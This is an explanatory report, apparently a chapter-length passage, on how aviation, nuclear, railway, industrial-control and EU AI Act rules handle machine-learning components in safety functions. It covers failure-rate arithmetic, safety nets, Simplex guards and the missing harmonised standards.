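In a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, EASA explains how it expects applicants to deal with these problems. One of the paper's examples, a system that uses a camera to guide a landing, makes the steps easy to follow.

The **operational domain** of the landing camera might be paved runways in daylight with a certain minimum visibility. Single limits are often easy to set, but combinations are harder. Ten conditions with five possible ranges each produce almost ten million combinations, and many of the conditions depend on each other, as when the right landing speed varies with the weather. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the domain from recorded data instead, so that a new situation counts as inside if it is close enough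 to recorded ones. This captures combinations that experts might overlook, but it may exclude safe conditions that are missing from the recordings.

Data management requires training and test images that cover the whole operational domain, with correct labels and a documented origin. An average over a large test set can hide poor coverage of particular conditions. If only 40 of 100,000 test images show a wet runway at dusk, the system could recognise all 40 and still have an error rate of up to 7.5 percent in those conditions.

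**Learning assurance** is the planned work that gives enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The applicant sets performance targets, tests the model on separate data, and puts a numerical limit on how much worse it may do on new inputs than on the training data. EASA requires the model to stop learning before it goes into service. The applicant must then show that the version on the aircraft performs as well as the trained model. Changing the processor later requires a new analysis of which evidence still holds.

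In robustness tests, developers add noise and small changes to the images and try unusual or adverse conditions. For the landing camera, these might include glare, dirt on the lens and a runway half hidden by fog. The altered road signs discussed earlier show why ordinary test images are not enough.

**Monitoring.** The system records data so that its developer can check its performance in service and investigators can reconstruct an accident. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) advises regulators to ask how an applicant will detect worsening performance, drift, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour. If airports install new lights that confuse the camera, the developer has to train a new version and assemble evidence for it. Adaptation is therefore slower than in a robotaxi, but this process prevents a hasty repair from reaching every aircraft overnight.

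Applicants also have to explain the system's outputs well enough for engineers to investigate errors and for pilots to use the system properly. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The pilot also needs training, a suitable alert and enough time to take over.

EASA separately grades AI by how much it does on its own. At level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it works with a person who oversees it, and at level 3 it may act with little or no human involvement. These levels do not replace the DAL, because a level 1 assistant could still be dangerous if pilots relied on it in thick fog.

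### What is binding today

Almost all of the AI-specific material is still a proposal or voluntary guidance. Existing aviation law applies to AI, so a neural network in the flight controls would have to meet the same safety targets as any other system. EASA has not yet settled which evidence will be enough to show that it meets them.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Existing aircraft safety rules | Binding, whatever technology a system uses |
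| Concept paper, issue 02 (March 2024) | Guidance that applicants can use until rules exist |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed specifications |
| Concept paper, proposed issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft guidance |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard |

The second issue of the concept paper describes itself as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but EASA can use it as a basis for discussing a particular project. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency has handled early applications through special conditions, and they expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's account of its work in September 2026 lists guidance, proposals and research but no approval.

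NPA 2025-07, a "notice of proposed amendment", contains general specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to EASA, it responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aviation through aviation's own rules. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general specifications to individual parts of aviation.

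EASA (2026) published the proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to level 3 and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

The industry standard is behind schedule. EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, are writing it together, as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. EUROCAE (2025) opened a draft for comment in August 2025, and at that time SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Three supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

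The committee has agreed that the first version will cover only DAL C and D, so publication would not open the most critical functions to AI. The US regulator, the FAA, also has a more basic objection, that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished product. It wants figures for the finished model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. This is reasonable because a careful process can still produce a bad model. But relying on measurements alone would bring back the problem of 3 billion test hours, so regulators will probably need to assess both the process and the finished model.

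### Redundancy and shared causes

Aircraft makers normally meet the strictest targets with redundancy, so that no single failure can cause a disaster. Suppose each of two channels has a probability p of 1 in 100,000 of failing in any flight hour, and an accident happens only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the probability of an accident in any flight hour is p², or 1 in 10 billion, which is ten times better than the target.

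Now suppose that a share β of the failures has a cause that disables both channels together. Then

chance of losing both ≈ β × p + [(1 − β) × p]².

If β is 1 percent, the first term is 1 in 10 million, and the second is small enough to ignore. The pair then fails 1,000 times as often as it would if the failures were independent, and 100 times as often as is allowed for a catastrophic failure. A third channel barely helps if the same cause disables it too.

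Meeting the target of one in a billion requires that no more than about 1 in 11,000 failures have a shared cause. To show this by the rule of three, engineers would need to observe about 33,000 failures without finding one that had a shared cause. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that would take about 3.3 billion hours of operation. This illustrates Butler and Finelli's argument that proving independence takes about as long as proving the target directly.

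Two neural networks may share causes of failure even if different companies build them. If both were trained on the same photographs, and none showed a runway under fresh snow, both may miss a snow-covered runway on the same approach. Wrong labels in a shared dataset would have a similar effect. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated, and highly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even those from different providers. Aircraft networks are much smaller and do different tasks, so these results do not show how large β would be for them, but they are a good reason not to assume that networks from two suppliers fail independently.

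A backup is safer if it works differently from the system it backs up. A radio landing aid, for example, does not depend on what the runway looks like, so snow that interferes with a camera would be less likely to affect it. Tan also describes a proposal by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby to put a simple, well-proven guard around a component that engineers can't fully trust. The guard checks the component's outputs during operation and can reject them.

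### A safety net around a neural network

Engineers can build a nearly perfect guard for a neural network if they already know the correct output for every input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on systems that tell pilots how to avoid colliding with another aircraft.

ACAS X is a planned successor to today's collision-avoidance system, which often gives false alarms. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a table for turns alone, shrunk to about 1/180 of its original size, exceeds 2 gigabytes, whereas a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

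A small neural network can learn most of the table and takes up far less space, but it gets some entries wrong. A wrong answer might tell the pilot to turn towards the other aircraft. The researchers therefore ran the trained network on every entry in the table and stored the correct advice in a list wherever the network was wrong. In flight, the system would check this list first and use the network only for situations not on it.

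The study used two simplified, open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | about 2.2 million | about 36.5 million |
| Share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions stored | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

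The two systems would take up about 228 MiB together, which fits on the flight computer. More efficient storage could reduce VCAS to an estimated 20 MiB. Each decision took less than 50 microseconds on average on a desktop processor. An aircraft's computer is slower, but ACAS X needs only about one decision per second, which leaves plenty of time.

With this design, a less accurate network makes the list of exceptions longer but doesn't make the system less safe. The design also deals with one of EASA's hardest demands, the numerical limit on errors with new inputs, because developers who have checked every possible input don't need a statistical estimate. Christensen and colleagues note that EASA acknowledges in its own paper that statistical limits are usually too loose for large networks.

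However, the guarantee covers only the situations in the table. HCAS uses 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, which are 9 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced. With that spacing, an aircraft at 13 degrees is treated as if it were at 9 degrees. Lookups in the original tables blend the values of neighbouring entries, so the two methods may give different advice near a point where it changes. An earlier study checked whole ranges of inputs rather than single points, but only for fixed speeds and one moment in the encounter. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the table is right or whether the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly.

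The tested systems are much simpler than the real one. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of the full system for drones would have about 1.2 billion situations, compared with 53,792 in each part of HCAS. They present their results as a demonstration of the method, not as an estimate of the size of a certified system.

More fundamentally, the method cannot be extended to cameras. A greyscale image with 10,000 pixels and 256 levels of brightness has 256^10,000 possible versions, so nobody could list the right answer for each. Safety nets are therefore useful for compressing a function that engineers have already specified completely, but not for tasks such as recognising a runway, which have no such specification.

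### Do the rules keep useful AI out of aircraft?

Christensen and colleagues cite studies that fitted machine learning into existing development methods up to DAL C, the highest level researchers have demonstrated so far. One of the studies was on recognising runway signs. All were research projects, not approvals for passenger aircraft.

The clearest case involving a regulator is at DAL D. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network meets the rules. Collins deliberately chose a function that could do little harm, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. This is a sensible way to begin, but it provides little evidence about whether the same methods would be enough for flight controls.

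EASA's initial position is to accept no machine-learning component at DAL A or B. Critics can reasonably object that this excludes AI from the functions where it could prevent the most serious accidents. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work in the industry, mention systems that could detect unexpected obstacles and calculate a safe path around them. They also warn that if the FAA and EASA demand different evidence, the cost of satisfying both could keep such systems off the market.

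The same argument supports releasing robotaxis early, but it is weaker for airliners. Airline accidents are already so rare that a new system could improve the record only slightly but could make it much worse. The argument is stronger for helicopter rescues in bad weather, where the crew already accept more risk and better vision could save both them and the people they are looking for.

EASA replies that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no special approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that NPA 2025-07 also leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". This approach suits maintenance planning or altitude advice, but it does not help a developer whose system would fall under DAL A or B,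 because nobody has yet agreed on what evidence would be proportionate at those levels.

Classifying a system as advisory can also understate its risk. Tan cites research showing that both experts and beginners come to rely too much on automation, and that training alone does not prevent this. If pilots stop checking the advice, errors may have more serious effects than those assumed when the system's DAL was set.

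Advisory systems could nevertheless provide some of the missing evidence. If the landing camera flew on 6,000 aircraft for ten hours a day, it would accumulate 30 million flight hours in about 16 months. If it made no dangerous error in that time, the record would support a failure rate below one per 10 million flight hours, the limit for hazardous failures. This would only work if the aircraft recorded every error and the conditions stayed the same when the camera was used for more than advice. The same fleet would need more than a century to gather enough evidence for the catastrophic limit, so a camera whose failure could be catastrophic would need an independent backup or a guard that does not rely on machine learning.

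## Nuclear plants, railways and industrial control: limits on AI in safety functions

Nuclear plants, railways and chemical works have long used simple protective systems that act when something else goes wrong. These systems perform safety functions, which are actions that bring a machine to a safe state or keep it there, such as shutting down a reactor, stopping a train before a red signal, or closing the fuel valve of an overheating furnace. Advisory software may predict when a pump will wear out or find the right page in a manual, but it leaves the action to a person. Regulators accept AI much more readily in an advisory role, although bad advice can also make accidents more likely.

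### The 2024 paper by three nuclear regulators

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement, such as pressure or temperature, crosses a fixed limit. The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the US (NRC) call this automation, because the system follows rules people set in advance. An autonomous system can also respond to situations it wasn't programmed for. Their *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sorts uses of AI by how independently the AI acts and how much harm its failure could do.

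| | AI informs or assists a person | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region 1: most freedom to use AI | Region 2: less time to correct a mistake |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region 3: for example, help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region 4: for example, AI-optimised control and protection |

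In region 3, staff have time to check the AI's output, though an error they miss could still be dangerous. In region 4, they may not be able to check it in time, so either the AI must work correctly or a more robust system must contain its failure.

The regulators also show how AI in a low-risk region can affect safety indirectly. In their example, an AI system analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop can force the reactor to shut down. For a protection system that is needed only occasionally,

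failures of protection per year = shutdowns needed per year × probability of failure each time.

If a reactor needs to shut down once every two years and its protection system fails once in 10,000 attempts, protection fails about once in 20,000 years. If reduced maintenance raises the number of shutdowns needed to two a year, protection fails about once in 5,000 years, four times as often, even though the protection system hasn't changed. Other safety systems would still have to fail before radiation escaped.

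The three regulators write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This is slightly too strong, because the rule of three also works for a model that no longer learns. But serious reactor emergencies are rare and varied, so developers would have to test mostly on simulated ones, which leave out any conditions that nobody thought to include.

The regulators therefore mainly suggest relying on the design of the whole system. A conventional device can restrict the AI's output to a range where every value is safe. For example, if 90 percent of a cooling pump's full flow is always enough to cool the reactor, an AI that can only vary the flow between 90 and 100 percent can waste electricity but cannot overheat the reactor.

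The regulators also see uses where the benefits of AI could clearly outweigh the risk. For example, workers handle some radioactive materials in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall. An AI-controlled robot could spare them exposure to radiation, and the regulators think the risk of the robot damaging the cabinet may be negligible by comparison.

The paper contains neither requirements nor official guidance, and approval by one of the three regulators would not bind the other two.

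### Where nuclear plants use AI

American nuclear plants have quickly adopted AI to assist staff. In 2026 suppliers offered it to the operators of nearly all the country's 94 reactors, and most accepted, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One product is NIVA, a virtual assistant that the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August.

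No regulator appears to have publicly approved a learned component in a reactor protection system. Plants keep some details of their safety systems confidential, so this is not conclusive. But in 2024 the three regulators described experience with AI in nuclear safety as limited, and a supplier that won such an approval would have good reason to announce it. Nuclear News' *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* (2023) reported that the NRC expected applications involving AI "within the next few years".

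The NRC has not treated the lack of AI-specific rules as a major obstacle. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis of the NRC says that the agency's existing regulations are flexible enough to adapt to AI, but that verifying whether people can explain a model's output is less straightforward. His September presentation, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (2025), covered whether the agency should develop guidance on AI.

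In May 2026 the NRC was seeking a contractor to list how nuclear plants use AI or plan to use it, and to compare the resulting cybersecurity risks with the agency's existing guide. The contractor will also draft a framework for assessing AI, according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026). The need for a list suggests that the NRC does not yet know all the ways plants use AI or plan to use it. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the agency is also revising its AI strategy, but the officials it quotes mostly discuss how AI can help the NRC's own staff.

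The NRC website now refers to "SI", or super intelligence, in nuclear plants. A presidential order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to use this term for what federal law calls AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* explains. The new term does not mean that plants have installed a more powerful technology.

International bodies help regulators compare methods, but national regulators license the reactors. The NRC exchanges information on AI with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and with several countries. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has gone further with an exercise on AI that monitors a plant in real time. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes how participants developed a use case and mock safety material for it. This lets regulators find out where they disagree before a company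 submits a real application.

### The failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electrical or electronic systems. Its four safety integrity levels (SILs) set limits on dangerous failures, with one scale for functions needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions needed more often or all the time.

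| Level | Chance of failure each time it is needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed often | Failure-free testing to show the level's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 30 trials or 300,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 300 trials or 3 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3,000 trials or 30 million hours |
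| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 30,000 trials or 300 million hours |

The figures in the last column come from the rule of three. Almost any developer can run 30 realistic trials, but 300 million hours is about 34,000 years. A rarely needed function is therefore much easier to test than one that works continuously, as long as the trials resemble real emergencies.

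A developer usually cannot claim a safety integrity level just by counting successful trials. IEC 61508 applies its numerical limits mainly to random hardware faults. For software, it prescribes development methods that become stricter at each higher level, much as DO-178C does for aircraft.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. The entry concerns programs that use AI to correct faults while running, though people sometimes cite it as a ban on AI. As worded, it does not cover a neural network that detects people on a track. A developer may also use a method that is not recommended if it can justify the choice to the assessor. The rest of the standard is a greater obstacle because, like DO-178C, it calls for developers to trace each requirement into the code.

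The railway software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, has a similar entry on AI and also advises against it at the higher levels. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the same basic difficulty as in aviation, which is that a learned component's behaviour comes mostly from data. A railway assessor would have to judge whether a million photographs of railway lines are enough. The paper, whose contributors include engineers from the French national railway, SNCF, covers only models that finish learning before they enter service.

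The standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on more specific advice. Their technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, published in January 2024, describes risks and available methods. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is to include requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, TS 22440 covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's mistakes, and AI tools that help engineers design or check safety functions.

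ISO/IEC registered the requirements part of TS 22440 as a project in May 2024. The part with examples was still a committee draft when voting and comments on it closed on 11 April 2026. Even when finished, TS 22440 will be a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

### A safety case for trains that detect obstacles

Many driverless metros don't need AI to look for obstacles, because walls, fences and platform doors keep people off the track. Trains on open lines may meet people, fallen trees or cars on level crossings.

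A train moving at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of

v² ÷ 2a

to stop. At 160 km/h, with a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, this is about 1.4 kilometres. A freight train moving at 40 km/h and slowing at 0.5 metres per second squared needs only about 120 metres. Slow trains are therefore a sensible place to start, because a camera can see that far in reasonable weather.

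In 2023 Mario Gleirscher, Anne Haxthausen and Jan Peleska worked out the numerical part of a safety case for driverless, low-speed freight trains. Their design has three modules, each with two detection channels, and a voter that combines the modules' results. They assessed how often the image software, including neural networks, would misclassify images, and used these error rates in a mathematical model of the whole system. They concluded that the rate of dangerous failures could be acceptable in particular settings if certain assumptions held.

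This calculation is encouraging, but it is not an approval to run a train. Its most questionable assumption is that the modules fail independently. As with redundant aircraft channels, even if only a small share of errors have a common cause, they could account for most of the danger. Thick fog, for example, could blind every camera at once, so adding radar, which works in fog, would probably help more than another camera.

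### Guidance on AI in industrial control

Factories, power stations and waterworks use operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They wrote that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

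The agencies' main reason is that these models can generate plausible but false information. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same question may produce different answers. Such variation is unacceptable in a system that decides whether to close a valve, though it is harmless in a draft e-mail.

The agencies are less concerned about smaller predictive models, which some industrial controllers already run to spot unusual readings, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. Language models mostly run on a company's business network, sometimes using data exported from the plant. The agencies recommend sending this data out of the plant without giving the AI permanent access to the plant's network. An attacker who takes over the AI then has no easy route to the pumps and valves.

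They also advise companies to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system. Human supervision has weaknesses, though. A fast process can go out of control before the operator notices, and operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant manually. A company that counts on manual control as its backup therefore needs to practise it regularly.

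The advice is voluntary, unlike the EU AI Act's rules for critical infrastructure. The agencies appear not to have revised it since, though they have addressed related problems. ExecutiveGov reports that CISA and other US departments published advice in April 2026 on "zero trust" in operational technology, where a network keeps checking every user and device. The National Security Agency followed in October with a similar document for national security and defence systems. Both documents could make industrial AI harder to attack, but neither addresses mistakes that a model makes without being attacked.

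### A simple system that can override the AI

Engineers can gain some of AI's benefits without trusting it completely by pairing it with a simpler system that they can verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this arrangement, called Simplex. The simpler system takes over when the AI's output would be unsafe, whereas the aircraft safety nets described earlier store corrections for a network's known errors.

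*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to self-driving cars. The AI proposes an action, and the safety layer checks it against fixed limits. If the action fails, the safety layer sends the limits to the AI, which proposes another action. If that fails too, the safety layer carries out its own safe action, which in the earlier version of the design was always a full stop.

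A safety layer can check each action the AI proposes and substitute its own action if the proposal fails. The final action is then safe, regardless of how good the AI is, as long as the check never passes an unsafe proposal and a safe action is always available.

To detect obstacles, the safety layer uses a laser sensor and a conventional algorithm whose limits engineers can calculate. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

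y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. For illustration, let k be 0.01 and b be 0.1 metres. A crate half a metre high is then certain to be detected from 40 metres away. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from up to about 69 km/h. If it is travelling at 54 km/h, it needs about 26 metres. The AI may have missed the crate entirely, but the car still stops with about 14 metres to spare.

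An obstacle 20 centimetres high is certain to be detected only within 10 metres, so the guarantee limits the car to about 30 km/h. It also leads to unnecessary stops, which asking the AI for a second proposal is meant to reduce.

Bansal and colleagues also let the safety layer use some information from the AI, such as the position of lane markings, although safety standards normally prohibit this. They show that the guarantee still holds under certain conditions, one of which allows the layer to use functions that don't depend on the AI's obstacle detector. These functions can still read the same sensors as the detector, so engineers would also need to consider how a dirty or damaged sensor could affect both.

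### When there is no simple safe state

A full stop is a useful fallback because a stopped car usually does little harm. But the proof requires that, in every situation the system may enter, the safety layer has a safe action that also leaves it with a safe action for the next moment.

A nuclear reactor does not automatically meet this condition once it has shut down. Inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. Right after shutdown, this heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power, or around 200 megawatts for a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. A day later it is still about 13 megawatts, enough to boil away roughly 20 tonnes of water an hour.

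At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake. The tsunami that followed knocked out most of the power for cooling, and all three cores melted. The plant's protection system used no AI. The accident shows that a safety function can work as designed and still not bring a plant to a lasting safe state.

Suppose an AI system managed the cooling after such an accident and chose which pumps to run, which valves to open and when to release steam. A guard could reject an obviously bad command, such as closing every water valve. But if the guard only switched the AI off, the fuel would keep heating up. To take over, the guard would have to choose a workable combination of pumps and valves itself, with some of them broken and some instruments giving false readings. A guard that could do this would no longer be simple, and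 verifying it might be nearly as hard as verifying the AI.

Stopping is the right response to most train faults, but a burning train that stops in a long tunnel may trap its passengers in smoke. Continuing to the exit may be safer if the train can still move and the line ahead is clear.

Engineers can sometimes redesign a machine so that a simple guard can keep it safe. Some newer reactors store water above the core and use gravity and natural circulation to cool it for about three days without pumps or operators, which gives staff time to restore power or bring in more water. The guard only has to open a few valves to start the cooling, which is simple enough to verify. Adding this kind of cooling system to an existing plant is expensive, but it protects against ordinary equipment failures as well as AI mistakes.

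## The EU AI Act: which uses it treats as high-risk

Regulators who each deal with one sector set the rules for aircraft, reactors and railways. The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), covers many sectors. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for uses it treats as high-risk. A company must show that a high-risk system meets these requirements before selling it. None of these requirements applies yet, because an amending law of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them.

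### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system can become high-risk as part of a product or because of its intended use.

Under the product route, AI is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and an EU product law listed in the Act's Annex I requires an outside body to assess that product. AI that decides whether a lift's doors can close safely could be high-risk, while AI that only shortens waiting times normally would not be. A sepsis alarm would probably qualify too, because EU medical device law requires outside assessment of most software that guides diagnosis.

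An AI system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which groups uses into eight areas such as employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The infrastructure entry covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Annex III also includes AI that dispatches emergency services, so an AI version of the London ambulance system that failed in 1992 would be high-risk. The list includes software that scores a person's credit but not models that forecast house prices, such as Zillow's.

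A provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market) cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by having a person approve the system's output. The European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. This is sensible because the person may be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus.

Both routes depend on the term "safety component". The Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) clarified its meaning. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

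### Why aircraft, cars and trains form a separate group

Annex I has two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, alongside the product's own law. Section B covers aircraft, cars, trains and ships' equipment, and the requirements apply to them mainly through sector law. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for these sectors.

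The sectors in Section B already have their own systems for approving designs, and EU lawmakers did not want to interfere with them. In aviation, EASA has proposed detailed specifications that would add the Act's requirements to its own rules. A company running robotaxis in Europe would have to satisfy vehicle-approval law, and the Act's article on robustness would not apply to it directly.

"Take into account" is a weak phrase, because a sector's rules could still be looser than the Act's. This matters more for cars than for airliners, because carmakers have less experience of proving that learned software is safe, and aviation regulators already demand far more evidence than the Act requires.

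The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes industrial robots, from Section A to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law. These requirements must give a level of protection consistent with the Act's and must apply by 2 August 2028.

| | Examples | How the requirements apply | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III | water supply, traffic control, ambulance dispatch | directly | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
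| Annex I, Section A | medical devices, lifts, toys | directly, alongside product law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I, Section B | aircraft, cars, trains, machinery | mainly through sector law | set by sector rules | set by sector rules; machinery by 2 August 2028 |

### What Article 15 requires

The Act deals most directly with faults, attacks and drift in Article 15. Its first paragraph requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. This covers drift, because a model that gets steadily worse is not performing consistently. But it sets no numerical limit on how far performance may fall, and the choice of measure can hide a decline. For example, a provider that tracked only AUROC could call a sepsis alarm consistent even if a much smaller share of its alerts were correct because sepsis had become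 rarer.

The second paragraph of Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no deadline. The third requires providers to state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover robustness and known circumstances that could affect performance. A buyer therefore learns the results of the provider's tests, but may not learn how the system would perform in other tests.

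The fourth paragraph requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. These would include a bit flip or the map error that contributed to Cruise's car moving off again. The Act suggests redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans, but sets no limit on how often one cause may disable both the main system and its backup. As with the paired aircraft channels described earlier, a system can count as redundant even if shared causes cancel most of the benefit. The paragraph also sets no time limit for recovery.

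Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must also control feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. For example, a false sepsis alarm may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics. If the model then learns from the antibiotics that the patient had sepsis, it will treat the alarm as correct. This clause covers one kind of drift, but not the kind that occurs when the world changes and the model stays fixed. Most safety-critical models are likely to be fixed, and their main protections are the general requirement for consistent performance and the provider's duty to monitor the system after sale.

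The fifth paragraph (European Union, 2024) requires systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. They must detect and respond to attacks as well as prevent them, which comes closer to resilience than a requirement for robustness alone. The list does not include deliberate bit flips, but the general wording seems to cover them. The paragraph does not define the attacker. A sign detector may withstand stickers on 5 percent of a sign but not on 20 percent, and it may resist someone who has never seen the model but not someone with a copy.

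The law is right to leave out numbers, because a failure rate that suits a gas valve would make little sense for software that ranks job applicants, and because suitable tests will change as attacks improve. Lawmakers expected technical standards to supply the detail.

### The missing standards

A harmonised standard is a voluntary standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Without such a standard, a provider has to decide for itself what "appropriate" robustness means, and the regulator may disagree.

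The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver the standards for the Act. A draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025. In July 2026 the European Union gave the late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. No harmonised standard for Article 15 appears to have been published since.

The gap also affects who checks a product. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can do this only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications adopted by the Commission, cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. Until they do, a manufacturer may have to pay for an outside assessment.

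In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to limit their liability by considering the state of science and technology. The international standards described earlier, such as IEC 61508, can help, though they were not written for learned models.

### A learned pressure controller in a water network

Suppose a city's water company wants a neural network to operate its pumps and valves. The network would keep the pressure within limits, save electricity and reduce leaks. Pressure that is too low can let dirty groundwater seep in through cracks, and a valve that closes too fast can burst a pipe. If a valve stops the flow almost instantly, the pressure rises by

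density of water × speed of the pressure wave × change in the water's speed.

If water flowing through a metal pipe at 1 metre per second stops suddenly, and the pressure wave travels at about 1,000 metres per second, the pressure rises by about 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1 million pascals, or 10 bar. Many water mains normally run at about 3 to 6 bar.

The product route probably doesn't apply, because the EU's pressure-equipment law excludes water supply networks. That leaves Annex III. Its infrastructure entry has three conditions, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026): the system must be a safety component, it must serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and a "critical entity" must use it.

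Water supply is on the list, so the second condition is met. The third depends on whether the country has designated the company as critical under a separate EU law. A large city's supplier is a likely candidate for designation. If a small town's supplier is not designated, it could use the same controller without the system being classed as high-risk, even though a mistake could make its customers just as ill.

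The first condition is harder to apply. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include an AI pressure sensor in a water network and a system that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights. A controller meant to prevent bursts resembles both. If the company bought the same controller only to save electricity, its classification would be less certain. The definition adopted in July would still cover the controller if its failure would endanger people, but the draft guidelines from May require the system to perform a direct safety function.

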